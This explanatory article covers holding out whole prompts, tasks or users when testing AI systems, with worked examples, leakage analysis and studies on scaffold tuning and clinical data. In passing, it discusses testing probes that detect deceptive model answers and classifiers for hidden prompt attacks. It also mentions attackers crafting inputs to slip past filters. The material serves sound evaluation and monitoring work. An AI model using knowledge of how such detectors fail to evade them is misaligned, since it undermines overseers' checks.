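# Holding out whole prompts, tasks or users when testing AI systems

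## What does it mean to hold out a whole prompt, task or user?

In machine learning, a held-out set is the part of a dataset that developers don't use to fit a system, so that they can test the system on it afterwards. They need one because a system that merely repeated the labels in its training data would get a perfect score on that data and fail on any other. *Cross-validation*, the page on testing in the manual for the widely used Python library scikit-learn, opens with this point.

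Data on AI systems tends to come in groups. For example, one prompt gets answers from many models, one user rates hundreds of answers, and one software repository supplies dozens of coding tasks. A developer setting aside test data can pick single items at random or hold out everything that belongs to a given prompt, task or user. Holding out whole prompts, tasks or users measures performance on new ones, whereas picking items at random mostly measures performance on ones already in the training data.

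### One table, split three ways

Suppose a language model has answered four prompts, and four users have each marked every answer as acceptable (1) or not (0).

| | User A | User B | User C | User D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1: write a cover letter | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Prompt 2: explain a tax rule | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Prompt 3: advise on a medicine dose | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Prompt 4: summarise an article | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

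A developer now trains a small predictor on these marks. It takes a prompt, the answer and the user's name, and returns the probability that the user accepts the answer. Each cell of the table is a record, or one scored observation. Each row and each column represents an entity, which is something that several records belong to. The entities here are prompts and users, but in other data they could be tasks, raters, AI agents or source datasets. The developer can set aside four of the sixteen records for testing.

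One way to choose the held-out marks is to draw them at random. Suppose the draw picks B's mark on prompt 1, D's on prompt 2, A's on prompt 3 and C's on prompt 4. Three marks from every user and three on every prompt stay in the training data. The test then measures how well the predictor fills in a missing mark when it has other marks from the same user and other marks on the same prompt.

The developer could instead hold out all of prompt 4. The test then measures how well the predictor can forecast what these four users will think of the answer to a prompt that nobody has marked. If the developer holds out all of user C instead, the test measures how well the predictor can forecast a new user's marks on prompts that other people have already marked.

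The test set has four records each time, but its difficulty varies a lot. User C rejected every answer. If three of C's marks are in the training data, a predictor can get the fourth right by learning that C always rejects, regardless of the answer. When all four are held out, the predictor can learn only from the other users' marks, and copying the majority of A, B and D gets one of C's four marks right, on prompt 3.

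The random draw is an item-level split, which assigns each record to training or test regardless of which entity it belongs to. The other two are grouped splits, which put all of an entity's records in either training or test. An entity is seen if it has records in the training data and unseen otherwise.

Medical researchers call the same two designs record-wise and subject-wise. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, argue that the choice between them should depend on the intended use. A tool that diagnoses new patients should be tested on patients who are not in its training data, and they found that record-wise tests often greatly overestimate how well such a tool performs. A tool that follows one patient over time can be trained and tested on the same person, provided the data are split by date. Chatbot makers face the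 same choice, since they may want to predict the next rating from a current user or the first rating from a new one. M. A. Little, in his part of the reply *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies*, disputes that a subject-wise split gives a correct estimate, even when the tool is meant for new people.

### Folds, crossed data and leakage

A single split leaves less data for training, and its result depends on which records end up in the test set. The usual remedy is k-fold cross-validation. The developer divides the data into k parts, called folds, trains on all but one, tests on the remaining one, and repeats this until each fold has been the test set once. The reported score is the average over the k rounds. For example, with 1,000 labelled requests and k = 5, a developer building a filter for harmful requests would train five separate filters and test each on the 200 requests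 left out of its training.

Ordinary k-fold assigns items to folds without regard to entity, so with five folds it is an item-level split repeated five times. Grouped k-fold puts all of an entity's items in the same fold. If 50 red-teamers (people whose job is to provoke a model into misbehaving) each wrote 20 of the 1,000 requests, each of the five folds would contain every request from ten of them. Leave-one-group-out is the extreme case, with one red-teamer in each fold and fifty rounds.

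The developer could group the data in the table above by prompt or by user because they are crossed, meaning that every user marked every prompt. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) includes a dataset of this form, in which ten automatic scorers stand in for human users and each scores every response. Other data are nested, meaning that each lower unit belongs to only one higher unit, as a coding issue belongs to one repository. Holding out a repository removes all its issues from training, whereas holding out a user from crossed data leaves every prompt in training with the other users' marks.

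Many collections combine crossing and nesting. In the evaluation behind *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, 22 language models answered the same questions, so models and questions are crossed. The questions in one of the evaluation's benchmarks, BIG-Bench Hard, are nested in tasks such as "Penguins in a Table", a set of word problems about small tables of data.

Leakage is information in training that would not be available in the use the test is meant to represent. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, sort it into eight types. Some are errors under almost any use, such as when copies of one jailbreak prompt appear in both the training and test sets, or when a developer uses the test records to choose a classifier's input features. But when training and test records come from the same people, Kapoor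 and Narayanan count it as leakage unless the claim is about data with that same dependence. Having user C's marks in both sets is therefore leakage if the developer reports an accuracy for new users, but not if the product will only ever serve users A, B, C and D.

Classifiers are often scored by AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose the test set is prompt 4, where A, B and D accepted the answer and C did not, and the predictor returns 0.9 for A, 0.4 for B, 0.5 for C and 0.8 for D. Two of the three acceptances score higher than C's rejection, so the AUC is 2/3. If the test set is user C instead, the AUC is undefined because C accepted nothing, which leaves no positive cases to rank. This happens more often with grouped test sets than with random ones.

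### Unseen by what?

"Unseen" is always short for "unseen by a particular fitted thing", and AI evaluations contain several things that somebody may have fitted.

| What developers fit | Data they fit it to | An entity unseen by it, for example |
|---|---|---|
| A language model | Pretraining text, then fine-tuning examples | A coding task that appears in neither |
| A probe (a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activations) or another safety classifier | Labelled prompts or transcripts | A dataset of deceptive answers left out of the labelled data |
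| A reward model (trained on human comparisons to predict which response people prefer) | Pairs of responses with a stated preference | A user who supplied no preferences |
| A predictor of benchmark scores | Past scores of AI models on tasks | An AI model with no scores in the fitting data |
| A prompt or scaffold | Tasks on which someone watched it succeed or fail | A task outside that development set |

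Test data is often new to a probe but not to the language model it is built on. Suppose a team trains a deception probe on three datasets and tests it on a fourth. If the fourth has been on the public web for years, the language model may have been trained on it, and the model's activations on familiar text need not resemble its activations on new text. The test is then good evidence about how well the probe transfers from three datasets to another, but weaker evidence about how well it works on conversations that are new to both the probe and the language model.

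*LoRe* (2025) fits a personalised reward model with a reward basis shared by all users and a set of weights for each user. It reports "seen accuracy" on new response pairs from users in the training data, and "unseen accuracy" on users absent from it. Before the test, the method learns each unseen user's weights from a few of their labelled examples, so these users are held out only from the fitting of the shared basis. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test set for reward models, uses "unseen" in a different sense. Roughly 70 per cent of it consists of unseen prompts from people's real use of language models, included to keep the test independent of the evaluations that developers later run on the finished language models.

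Fitting a scaffold is the easiest kind of fitting to overlook. A scaffold, also called a harness, is the code around a language model that feeds it prompts, connects it to tools and decides when to stop. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists things people do to a model after training, such as prompting it to break a task down, giving it access to a command line, and picking the best of several candidate responses. Developers can tune each of these based on results without changing the model's weights. *Grow the Harness, Not the Context* (2026) writes the agent working on task x as h(x; M, T), where M is the language model, T is its tools and h is the harness code. The experimenters keep M and T fixed and change only h. They divide the tasks into a training set that supplies experience, a "gate" set used to decide whether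 to accept a revised h, and a final set whose outcomes the optimiser never receives.

People also fit scaffolds to benchmarks by hand. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) examines STeP, then the leading agent on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on clones of real websites. STeP's developers had written fixed policies for the tasks in the benchmark. For tasks that involved going to a user's profile on the Reddit clone, the policy was to add a set suffix to the site's address. STeP solved 35.8 per cent of the tasks, over ten percentage points more than the next agent. Because the policies were written for these tasks, the tasks were not held out from the scaffold, even if the language model inside it had never been trained on them. The paper argues that STeP would score drastically lower on new websites. This is plausible, but WebArena had no held-out tasks to check it with.

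The same paper argues that the more general an agent is meant to be, the more the held-out set should differ from the training set. An agent with one fixed task needs only new samples, an agent for a whole domain, such as web browsing, needs held-out tasks, and a fully general agent needs held-out domains. Only one of the eight domain-general benchmarks in the paper's survey had suitable holdouts or plans for them. *HarnessFlow* (2026) falls in the middle of this range, because its test tasks are new to the harness but come from the same benchmarks as the tasks that shaped it. It splits each benchmark's tasks once at random. For the app-use benchmark AppWorld, 105 tasks are used for the search and 210 for the final test.

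A split of unseen environments can become a weaker test once developers have used it to guide their design choices. *On the Limits of Evaluating Embodied Agent Model Generalization Using Validation Sets* (2022) describes an agent that beat the best earlier models on a validation split of unseen environments but did worse than those models on a test split of other unseen environments. The developers suspect, but have not shown, that their design choices had become fitted to the validation split. To guard against this, METR (2024), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, recommends that evaluators tune on a development suite and score on a separate test suite. A much higher score on the development suite is a warning sign. Evaluators may still fix some failures on the test suite, such as a bug that cuts off the instructions, if the fix would help on practically any tasks. METR calls its recommendations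 informed guesses.

A tuned scaffold has also been exposed to the particular language model it was tuned with, so *Belief-Calibrated Optimization* (2026) kept the scaffold and the held-out tasks fixed and swapped in a model from a different family. *MLExpert* (2026) instead keeps the model fixed and changes the problems. An AI system tunes a scaffold around the small model gpt-4.1-nano, using the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and the scaffold is then tested on problems from three other years. The scaffold has not been exposed to those problems, but the model may have seen them in pretraining, and the split does not control for that. Because the model is the same throughout, the rise in score from 38.1 to 43.7 per cent after further training of the tuning system is easier to trust than either score alone.

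If an agent keeps learning as it works, a test also has to stop it from learning during the held-out tasks. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) freezes the agent's memory, skills or harness during these tasks, because otherwise the early ones would become training data for the later ones.

### When no split is needed

Many evaluations don't fit anything to data. For example, an evaluator may write the instructions once, run a finished language model on every task in a benchmark and report the share it solves. Because no records were used to adjust anything, none need to be held out, and setting some aside would only waste them.

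Even a small amount of fitting removes this exemption. Trying five prompts on the benchmark and reporting the best result counts as fitting, and so does choosing a classifier's alarm threshold after looking at its scores. If somebody later trains a predictor on the table of results to forecast how the next model will do, that predictor needs held-out models or tasks, even though the original evaluation needed none.

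Even when a test doesn't call for a split, the language model may have seen the tasks in its training data. Splitting a public benchmark in two doesn't solve this, because both halves were publicly available. METR's guidelines rely on tasks whose solutions are not on the public web, and also recommend filtering the training data. NIST withholds the test data from model developers in the evaluation programme it announced in July 2026, according to the trade outlet PYMNTS in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

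The evaluator must also decide how far to generalize from the sampled tasks. NIST separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. The two estimates can be close, but generalized accuracy has a wider margin of error because the benchmark could have included other questions from that universe. Two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Even generalized accuracy covers only similar questions. For example, GPQA-Diamond, one of the benchmarks NIST uses, consists of physics, chemistry and biology questions, so a margin of error calculated from it does not apply to a question about contract law.

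## Why do item-level splits overstate performance on unseen entities?

An item-level split lets a predictor learn how hard a prompt is, or how strict a user is, from other records of the same prompt or user. The predictor has no such records for a new prompt or user.

### What a few earlier records are worth

The random-intercept model puts a number on this help. Rabinowicz and Rosset (2019), in *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data*, use it as their basic example. It treats each outcome as a sum of three parts:

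outcome = mean + entity effect + noise

Suppose users score a chatbot's answers. The entity effect is how far one user's scores tend to lie above or below the mean over all users, and it has variance B across users. The noise is whatever makes the same user's scores differ from one answer to the next. It is independent of the entity effect and has variance E. The intraclass correlation, B/(B + E), is the share of total variance that comes from differences between entities. Assume for now that the developer knows the mean and both variances exactly.

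For a new user, the developer has no information about the entity effect, so the best prediction is the mean. The prediction error is then the entity effect plus the noise, and the expected squared error is B + E.

For a user with m earlier scores, the developer can do better. The average of those scores equals the mean, plus the user's entity effect, plus an average of m noise terms with variance E/m. Predicting that average outright would give too much weight to noise when m is small. The best prediction goes only part of the way from the overall mean to the user's own average:

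prediction = mean + w × (user's average − mean), where w = mB/(E + mB)

The squared error in estimating the entity effect is then (1 − w)²B + w²E/m, which simplifies to BE/(E + mB). *Small Area Shrinkage Estimation* (2012) derives the same quantity in different notation, and shows that no other unbiased predictor does better when the entity effects and the noise are normally distributed. The user's next score also has noise that earlier scores can't predict, so the total expected squared error is E + BE/(E + mB).

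Suppose that B = E = 0.5 and each user has given ten scores. An item-level test that holds out one of a user's scores leaves m = 9 in the training data. Then w is 0.9, the error in the entity effect is 0.25/5 = 0.05, and the total error is 0.55. The error for a new user is 1.0, so a developer who quotes 0.55 as the error for new users understates it by 45 per cent, even with the best possible predictor.

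The table gives the expected squared error for other values, always with B + E = 1.

| Earlier records of the entity | B = 0.1 | B = 0.5 | B = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unseen entity) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 9 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| 99 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.10 |

When entities differ little, even 99 earlier records barely help. When they differ a lot, a single earlier record does most of the work.

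Real predictors also use features, such as the length of an answer or the topic of a prompt. B then stands for the differences between entities that the features don't explain. If a developer finds a feature that explains why some users are strict, B shrinks and predictions for new users improve.

*Gradient Boosted Mixed Models* (2025) fits several models to the yearly wages of 595 Americans from 1976 to 1980 and tests them on wages from 1981 and 1982, so every person in the test is a seen entity. Linear regression on features such as education and occupation had a squared error of 0.193 on the log of wages. A model with an estimated effect for each person had an error of 0.040, about a fifth as much. With the personal effects removed, that model's error was 0.581, but 0.193 is the fairer comparison because plain regression achieved it with the same features.

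The item-level figure of 0.55 is a correct estimate of the error on an existing user's next score. Rabinowicz and Rosset prove that ordinary cross-validation is unbiased if the held-out records relate to the training data in the same way as future records will. They criticise the common belief that ordinary cross-validation is never suitable for correlated data.

### When the predictor ignores entities

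Item-level splits can overstate performance on unseen entities even when the predictor includes no entity effects. Rabinowicz and Rosset show this with a regression that estimates only the part of the outcome that all entities share. The entity effects in the training data still influence its coefficients, so it fits those entities a little better than new ones.

Holding out single scores overstates performance on new users even when the predictor has no information about who gave which score. Suppose ten users have each given ten scores, with B = E = 0.5 as before, and the predictor always guesses the average of its training scores. When the developer holds out one score, nine of the remaining 99 come from the same user and pull the average slightly towards that user's level. The expected squared error is 0.96 in this test and 1.06 for a new user, a much smaller gap than before.

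Part of the error of 1.06 comes from estimating the mean from only ten users. *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models* (Zhang, Do and Lee, 2026) divides the error in a new cluster, such as a hospital that supplied no training data, into the variance between clusters (B here), the residual variance (E here), and the error in estimating what the clusters have in common. Only the last part shrinks as the training data grow. In one of the paper's simulations B was 4 and E was 1, so no method could get below 5 on average. With 200 training records, the mixed model's error was 5.90 when the records came from five clusters and 5.21 when they came from forty.

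Statisticians can also get the easier score without choosing a split. *Bayesian comparison of latent variable models* (Merkle, Furr and Rabe-Hesketh, 2018) examines WAIC, a criterion that approximates cross-validation from a single fit to all the data. One version of WAIC corresponds to leaving out single records, and another to leaving out whole clusters. Researchers who use the popular programs BUGS, JAGS and Stan typically get the single-record version, although in psychometrics they usually want to draw conclusions about people outside the sample.

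Shortcuts for leave-one-group-out cross-validation can fail for a related reason. To save computing time, analysts often fit a model once to all the data, then reweight the result to approximate leaving one group out. But that fit already contains parameters learned from the group's own records. Riha, Jedhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation*, found that the standard form of this shortcut is often unreliable, and that averaging over the possible values of the group's parameters makes it much more reliable.

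### Recognising the entity from its features

The calculation for a seen user assumed that the developer knew which user gave each score. A predictor that isn't given the user's identity can often infer it from the features. Identity is especially useful when every record of an entity has the same label, because recognizing the entity is then enough to get the label right. This is the case E = 0 in the random-intercept model, where a single earlier record reduces the error to zero.

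Saeb and colleagues illustrate this with four imaginary people, ten walking-speed measurements from each, and an algorithm that diagnoses Parkinson's disease from speed alone. The two healthy people always walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and the two patients at 0.6 and 0.2. In an item-level test, the training data include the tested person's nine other measurements. Nobody else walks at 0.4 metres per second, so the algorithm can learn to label that speed healthy. It can learn the other three speeds in the same way, so its accuracy is 100 per cent. If the test holds out whole people instead, the algorithm has to rely on a general link between speed and disease. It gets the slow healthy person and the fast patient wrong, so its accuracy is about 50 per cent.

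The second figure depends on the algorithm. A rule that copies the label of the nearest speed in the training data would also get 100 per cent in the item-level test, so we can't use that score to tell it from a good rule. With whole people held out, the copying rule would get all four wrong, because each person's nearest neighbour in speed has the opposite diagnosis.

Speed has something to do with Parkinson's disease, but a model can also rely on a feature that is unrelated to the disease. In the exchange published as Little, Varoquaux and colleagues (2017), Saeb's group point out that in a small enough study one could "diagnose" any disease from the length of people's noses. Similarly, a filter for harmful requests could learn writers' spelling and favourite phrases if some of the people who write its training examples write only harmful requests and others only harmless ones. Classifiers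 that look for attacks hidden in prompts can learn to recognise the source dataset instead, if each dataset consists entirely of attacks or entirely of harmless text.

Whether a predictor exploits identity also depends on how flexible it is. *Gradient Boosted Mixed Models* includes simulations in which the methods predict new outcomes for clusters in the training data. In one, a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote or average their predictions) had a squared error of 2.56 when the features varied within each cluster, but 0.88 when they were constant within a cluster and so could identify it. Linear regression can't easily memorise these identifying features, and its error barely changed, from 2.55 to 2.53. The paper says memorised features could plausibly explain good random-forest scores in two similar simulations, though it doesn't test this explanation directly.

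### Experiments on people and their phones

Saeb and colleagues compared the two kinds of split on a public dataset in which 30 people carried a smartphone while sitting, standing, lying down, walking, and going up and down stairs. Each of the 10,299 records summarises 2.56 seconds of motion in 561 features and is labelled with the activity. They trained random forests on data from 2, 10 or 30 people, using 2, 10 or 30 folds, and repeated each test 100 times with new random draws.

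With item-level folds, the error was about 2 per cent with only two people and didn't change significantly with more people or folds. With whole people held out, two people and two folds gave an error of 27 per cent, because the random forest learned from one person and had to classify the other. The error fell to 9 per cent with 30 people, and to about 7 per cent when 30 folds left 29 of them for training. A team looking only at the item-level score would have concluded that recruiting more people wouldn't help, although it cut the error on new users by two thirds or more.

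This result probably arose because the forest learned how each person walks and sits. Identifying the person wouldn't be enough to predict the activity, because everybody in the dataset performed all six. Neighbouring snippets from one stretch of walking are also likely to be nearly identical, so an item-level split may often put a near-copy of a test record into the training data.

The activity data can't show which score is closer to the truth, because there were no other people to check against. To find out, the researchers simulated studies with 4 to 32 people, half of them ill, and 100 records from each person. Each feature was the sum of a disease effect, a personal offset, variation between one person's records, and a little extra noise. They measured the true error by testing each trained forest on ten new simulated people. The error from holding out whole people was close to the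 true error and changed with it as the number of people varied, while the error from item-level splits was far too low.

In the simulation, when there were few people, making the personal offsets larger left the item-level error unchanged but greatly increased the error on held-out people. The gap between the two errors was widest with the fewest people. It narrowed as the number of people grew, because people became harder to tell apart, but it hadn't closed at 32 people.

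The researchers built the personal offsets into the simulation, so it can't show whether real data contain them. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019) devised a check for real data in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*. They shuffle the diagnoses between people, so that all of one person's records get the same, possibly false, label. The features can then predict the label only by identifying the person. If a classifier trained and tested on an item-level split of the shuffled data still scores an AUC above 0.5, it must be recognising people.

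They tried this on voice recordings from 22 people in mPower, a smartphone study of Parkinson's disease. With shuffled labels, the AUC was typically about 0.95. The AUC with the true labels fell in the middle of the shuffled results, so the classifier had learned little or nothing about the disease. A classifier based on how people tap the screen did better with the true labels than with nearly all the shuffled ones, so it had learned something about the disease as well as about people's identities.

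The shuffled scores fell as the number of people rose from 22 to 42 and then to 240, which the researchers attributed to the difficulty of telling more people apart. But the minimum number of recordings per person fell at the same time, from 100 to 50 to 10. Fewer recordings of each person also make recognition harder, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of people.

*Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* tried to classify children as autistic or not from their movements, and the same shuffling showed that the classifier was recognizing individual children. Another classifier, trained to identify the child instead of the diagnosis, was right every time with an item-level split.

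### How often researchers have used the wrong split

Saeb and colleagues also reviewed papers from 2010 onwards that used phones or wearable sensors to predict clinical outcomes. They included only studies that had several records per person and whose models were not built for a single patient. Of the 62 papers that qualified, 28 used item-level splits and 34 held out whole people. Among the 47 papers that reported enough to calculate the error, the median was 5.6 per cent for those with item-level splits and 13.0 per cent for those that held out whole people.

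This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment on activity data, because the two groups of papers studied different conditions with different sensors, and some problems may have been easier. The finding that 45 per cent of the papers used an item-level split is better supported. Other researchers don't seem to have cited those papers much less often, with a median of 9 citations against 10.5 for the rest.

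### What makes the gap larger or smaller

In the random-intercept model, the gap between the errors on new and existing entities is mB²/(E + mB), so it grows with the variance between entities (B) and the number of earlier records per entity (m). A developer can use this formula to roughly estimate the gap before running any test. Suppose the total variance is scaled to 1, the intraclass correlation of users' scores is 0.3, and each user has given 20 scores. Then B = 0.3, E = 0.7 and m = 19, and the expected error is 0.73 when predicting one of an existing user's scores from the other 19, compared with 1.0 for a new user's score. Wilimitis and Walsh (2023), in *Practical Considerations and Applied Examples of Cross-Validation for Model Development and Evaluation*, likewise say that the way to split health data should depend on, among other things, the number of records, the correlation within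 a person's records and the intended use.

The number of entities doesn't appear in the formula. It matters when the predictor has to recognise entities from their features, because many entities are harder to tell apart than a few. It also matters when the developer has to estimate the mean. But if the predictor receives the user's name as an input, as a personalised reward model does, it can identify each user however many there are. With ten scores each and B = E = 0.5, the gap is still 0.45 with a million users. Developers of such a model can't rely on a large dataset to stop an item-level score from overstating performance on new users.

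The gap disappears if entities don't differ beyond what the features explain, because B is then zero. It also disappears if the predictor can't learn or represent the differences. Saeb's group accept that the second case is possible, but write that they have seen no sign of it in years of work with biomedical data.

There is no gap when each entity has only one record, because holding out the record also holds out the entity. A developer needs to check this separately for each kind of entity. If 1,000 users each rate one answer, a random split is also a split by user. But if those answers respond to only 20 prompts, each prompt has about 50 records, and the same split still tests the predictor on prompts it was trained on.

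## When is the score on held-out entities a valid estimate?

In the example of users who score a chatbot's answers, the predictor's expected error is 0.55 for a user with nine earlier scores and 1.0 for a user with none. We can't call either figure valid until the developer states which users the predictor is for. The target quantity is the performance, in a stated future use, that the developer wants a test score to estimate.

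### Stating the target

Rabinowicz and Rosset define the target as an average over two random draws, one of a training set and one of a future record:

target = average, over both draws, of loss(actual outcome, predicted outcome)

The loss measures the error on one record, such as the squared error. The target is an average over many possible training sets, so it describes a way of building predictors, and the one predictor that a developer ships may do somewhat better or worse. Cross-validation is unbiased if its score, averaged over many repetitions of the whole study, would equal the target. A single study's score can still be far from the target, especially with few entities.

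The developer also has to decide how much each entity counts. One of Rabinowicz and Rosset's datasets contains the Black Friday purchases of a shop's 5,891 customers, who made between 5 and 1,025 purchases each, with a median of 53. An average over purchases gives the busiest customer 205 times the weight of the least busy one, while an average over customers weights them equally. If busy customers are easier to predict, the average over purchases will look better than the average over customers, even with the same predictor and split. Rabinowicz and Rosset name very unequal group sizes as one reason a leave-one-group-out score can be biased.

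### When the folds match the future

Their Theorem 2.1 gives a general condition for cross-validation to be unbiased. It is enough that, whichever fold we hold out, the held-out fold and the remaining folds have the same joint distribution as the future records and the training set.

The proof relies on the fact that cross-validation calculates each fold's error by a fixed procedure. It fits the predictor to one member of the pair, predicts the outcomes in the other, and compares the predictions with the actual outcomes. Any fixed procedure gives the same average result on two pairs with the same joint distribution, so each fold's expected error equals the target, and so does the expected average over the folds. Rabinowicz and Rosset analyze only squared error, but this argument also works for other losses and for any algorithm, including random forests and neural networks.

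The theorem allows the records to depend on each other, as long as the remaining folds are as informative about the held-out records as the final training set will be about future records.

Suppose the developer wants to predict further scores from users already in the data. An item-level split, which holds out individual scores at random, then gives an unbiased estimate, because the training data contains the user's other scores both during testing and when the finished predictor is used.

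The entity effects of new users are independent of the training data, so a test set that shares users with the training data doesn't match new users. Holding out whole users restores the match, because the held-out users' effects are also independent of the training data.

Users already in the data can also change over time, which makes them partly like new users. Rabinowicz and Rosset give the example of measuring cities at one time and making predictions for them at another, when the city effects may have changed. If users' standards drift over the months, a random split of last year's scores will understate next year's error even for the same users.

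### Correcting the score instead of the split

Rabinowicz and Rosset also propose keeping the random split and adding the error that it misses. The expected squared error depends on how much the outcomes vary, how much the predictions vary, how far apart their means are, and how strongly outcome and prediction vary together. If held-out and future records have the same distribution when taken one at a time, and the predictor is linear in the way described below, only the last part can differ. This gives the correction:

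corrected score = cross-validation score + 2 × (covariance of outcome and prediction in the folds − the same covariance in future use)

In the earlier example, ten users have ten scores each, the entity and noise variances are both 0.5, and the predictor always predicts the average of its training scores. Holding out single scores gives an expected error of 0.964. Nine of the 99 training scores come from the same user as the held-out score. Each has a weight of 1/99 in the average and a covariance of 0.5 with the held-out score, so the covariance of outcome and prediction is 9 × 0.5/99, or about 0.045. For a new user this covariance is zero, so the expected error is higher by twice that amount, about 0.091, which brings it to 1.055.

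We could calculate the covariance here because the prediction is a weighted sum of the training outcomes, with weights that don't depend on those outcomes. Ordinary linear regression and ridge regression also have this property, but random forests and neural networks don't, and the covariance has no closed formula for them. The correction applies only to squared error, so it can't correct an accuracy or an AUC. It also requires that held-out and future records, considered individually, have the same distribution, and that the analyst know or estimate the covariances between outcomes. Most probes, reward models and safety classifiers fail at least one of these requirements, so their developers usually have to change the split instead.

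Where the correction applies, it seems to work well on average. In one simulation, Rabinowicz and Rosset generated 400 records in eight clusters and predicted outcomes in new clusters. The true error was 60.0, and the corrected score averaged about 60.1 whether they supplied the variances or estimated them from the data. But the corrected score had a standard deviation of 12 to 13, so a single study could easily be off by a fifth.

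With the Black Friday data, the correction also changed which model looked best. The researchers fitted three models to the purchases of 100 customers and tested them on 900 others, and repeated this 50 times. On average, the model that used only the product category predicted new customers' purchases best, and adding features such as age and gender didn't improve the predictions. The category-only model had the best corrected score, but not the best score in ordinary cross-validation.

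### What a grouped split needs

A grouped split doesn't guarantee a valid estimate for new entities. The held-out entities must also relate to the training entities in the same way that future entities will, and this condition can fail in several ways.

The entities in the data must be exchangeable with those the system will meet in use, which means that their joint distribution wouldn't change if we reordered them. Random recruitment from the target population would ensure this. Suppose instead that a company tests its predictor on paid raters who have all had the same training, and whose entity effects have a variance of 0.5. If the variance among real customers is 1.0 and the noise variance is 0.5 in both groups, the expected error is 1.5 for a new customer, but holding out whole raters estimates the error for a new rater, which is only 1.0.

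In a medical example from Little and colleagues, Little supposes that all the healthy people in a dataset are younger than all the ill ones. A classifier can then learn to detect age instead of illness. Holding out whole people doesn't expose this, because age and illness are correlated among the held-out people too. A developer can check for such a problem by building a special test set. Varoquaux describes a project that predicted people's age from brain scans. Older people also move more in the scanner, so the predictor could have relied on movement. The researchers therefore tested it on a subset of people in which age and movement were uncorrelated. Attackers who choose their inputs to get past a filter break exchangeability deliberately.

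Held-out entities must also have no hidden links to training entities that future entities won't have. Suppose users work for companies, and the total variance of 1.0 consists of 0.3 between companies, 0.2 between users in the same company, and 0.5 noise. If a held-out user has many colleagues in the training data and the predictor has each user's company as an input, it can learn the company effect almost exactly. The expected error is then about 0.7 for that user, but 1.0 for a user at a new company. If future users will be new employees of companies already in the training data, 0.7 is the right figure, and holding out whole companies would overstate the error.

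Links of this kind can be absent even where they seem likely. In *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017) used satellite tracking to model where 43 female elk chose to go. Performance looked outstanding when each elk's positions were spread over all the folds, and notably worse when whole elk were held out. It didn't fall further when elk with overlapping home ranges were also put in the same fold, so neighbouring elk apparently didn't give extra information about each other.

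The training folds should hold nearly as many entities as the final training set. *Nonparametric Regression Under Cluster Sampling* (Shimizu, 2024) derives the expected leave-one-group-out score for kernel regression, which predicts an outcome from training records with similar features. With G independent groups, the expected score is the noise variance, including any unexplained differences between groups, plus the error of a curve fitted to G − 1 groups. A predictor fitted to all G groups should usually have slightly lower error.

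This bias shrinks as the number of folds grows. For the predictor that guesses the average, the expected error on a new user is 1.055 after training on ten users, 1.061 after nine and 1.11 after five. Ten folds with one user in each therefore overstate the error by less than 1 per cent, and two folds by about 5 per cent. More flexible predictors can gain much more from extra entities, as the random forests did in the phone experiment by Saeb's group.

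Finally, the estimate is valid only if nobody has used the test entities to tune the predictor. Saeb's group say the most important issue with holding out whole people is that developers implicitly re-use the test data when they choose settings. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a filter, each with a true error of 30 per cent on new users. If the scores have independent, normally distributed sampling errors with a standard deviation of three points, the lowest measured error will average about 24 per cent. The effect is smaller if all the versions are tested on the same users, because their sampling errors are then correlated. Saeb's group suggest isolating the test set from the beginning, or running a replication study registered in advance. Developers can also nest the tuning inside the training folds.

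### When a grouped score is too pessimistic

Many products serve a mixture of seen and unseen users. Suppose 70 per cent of future records will come from users with nine earlier scores and 30 per cent from users with none. With errors of 0.55 and 1.0, the expected error is a weighted mean:

0.7 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.685

Reporting only the grouped score of 1.0 overstates the error by 46 per cent, and reporting only the item-level score of 0.55 understates it by about 20 per cent. Seen and new users should be weighted by their shares of future records rather than by their numbers, since seen users may send far more requests than new ones. The item-level score also applies to seen users only if they have about as many earlier scores once the system is in use as they had in the test. A user with only one earlier score has an expected error of 0.75, so assuming 0.55 for that user would be too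 optimistic.

If the predictor keeps learning after release, new users gradually become seen users. With the same variances, the expected error falls from 1.0 on a new user's first score to 0.55 on the tenth, and averages about 0.65 over all ten. A grouped split that never updates the predictor estimates only the error on the first score.

This weighting works for losses that are averages over records, but not for AUC, which compares positive cases with negative ones. In mixed use, some of those comparisons are between a seen user and an unseen one, and neither of the two separate AUCs includes them. To estimate the AUC for mixed use, the developer has to build a test set with the expected mixture and rank all its records together.

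### The dispute over holding out whole people

Saeb's group recommended holding out whole people when a tool will diagnose new patients. Little and Varoquaux reviewed the group's paper. The paper by Little and colleagues contains their comments and the group's reply.

Little's argument starts from a mixture model, in which each record is produced by choosing a person at random and then drawing independently from that person's own distribution. Records from one person resemble each other because they share a distribution, but once we know that distribution, one record doesn't help us predict another.

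Under this model, all records are independent draws from one overall mixture. A random split then gives the training and test sets the same distribution, as ordinary cross-validation assumes. A split by person gives them different distributions because they contain different people. Little concludes that the random split is valid here and that the split by person doesn't give a consistent estimate of the error.

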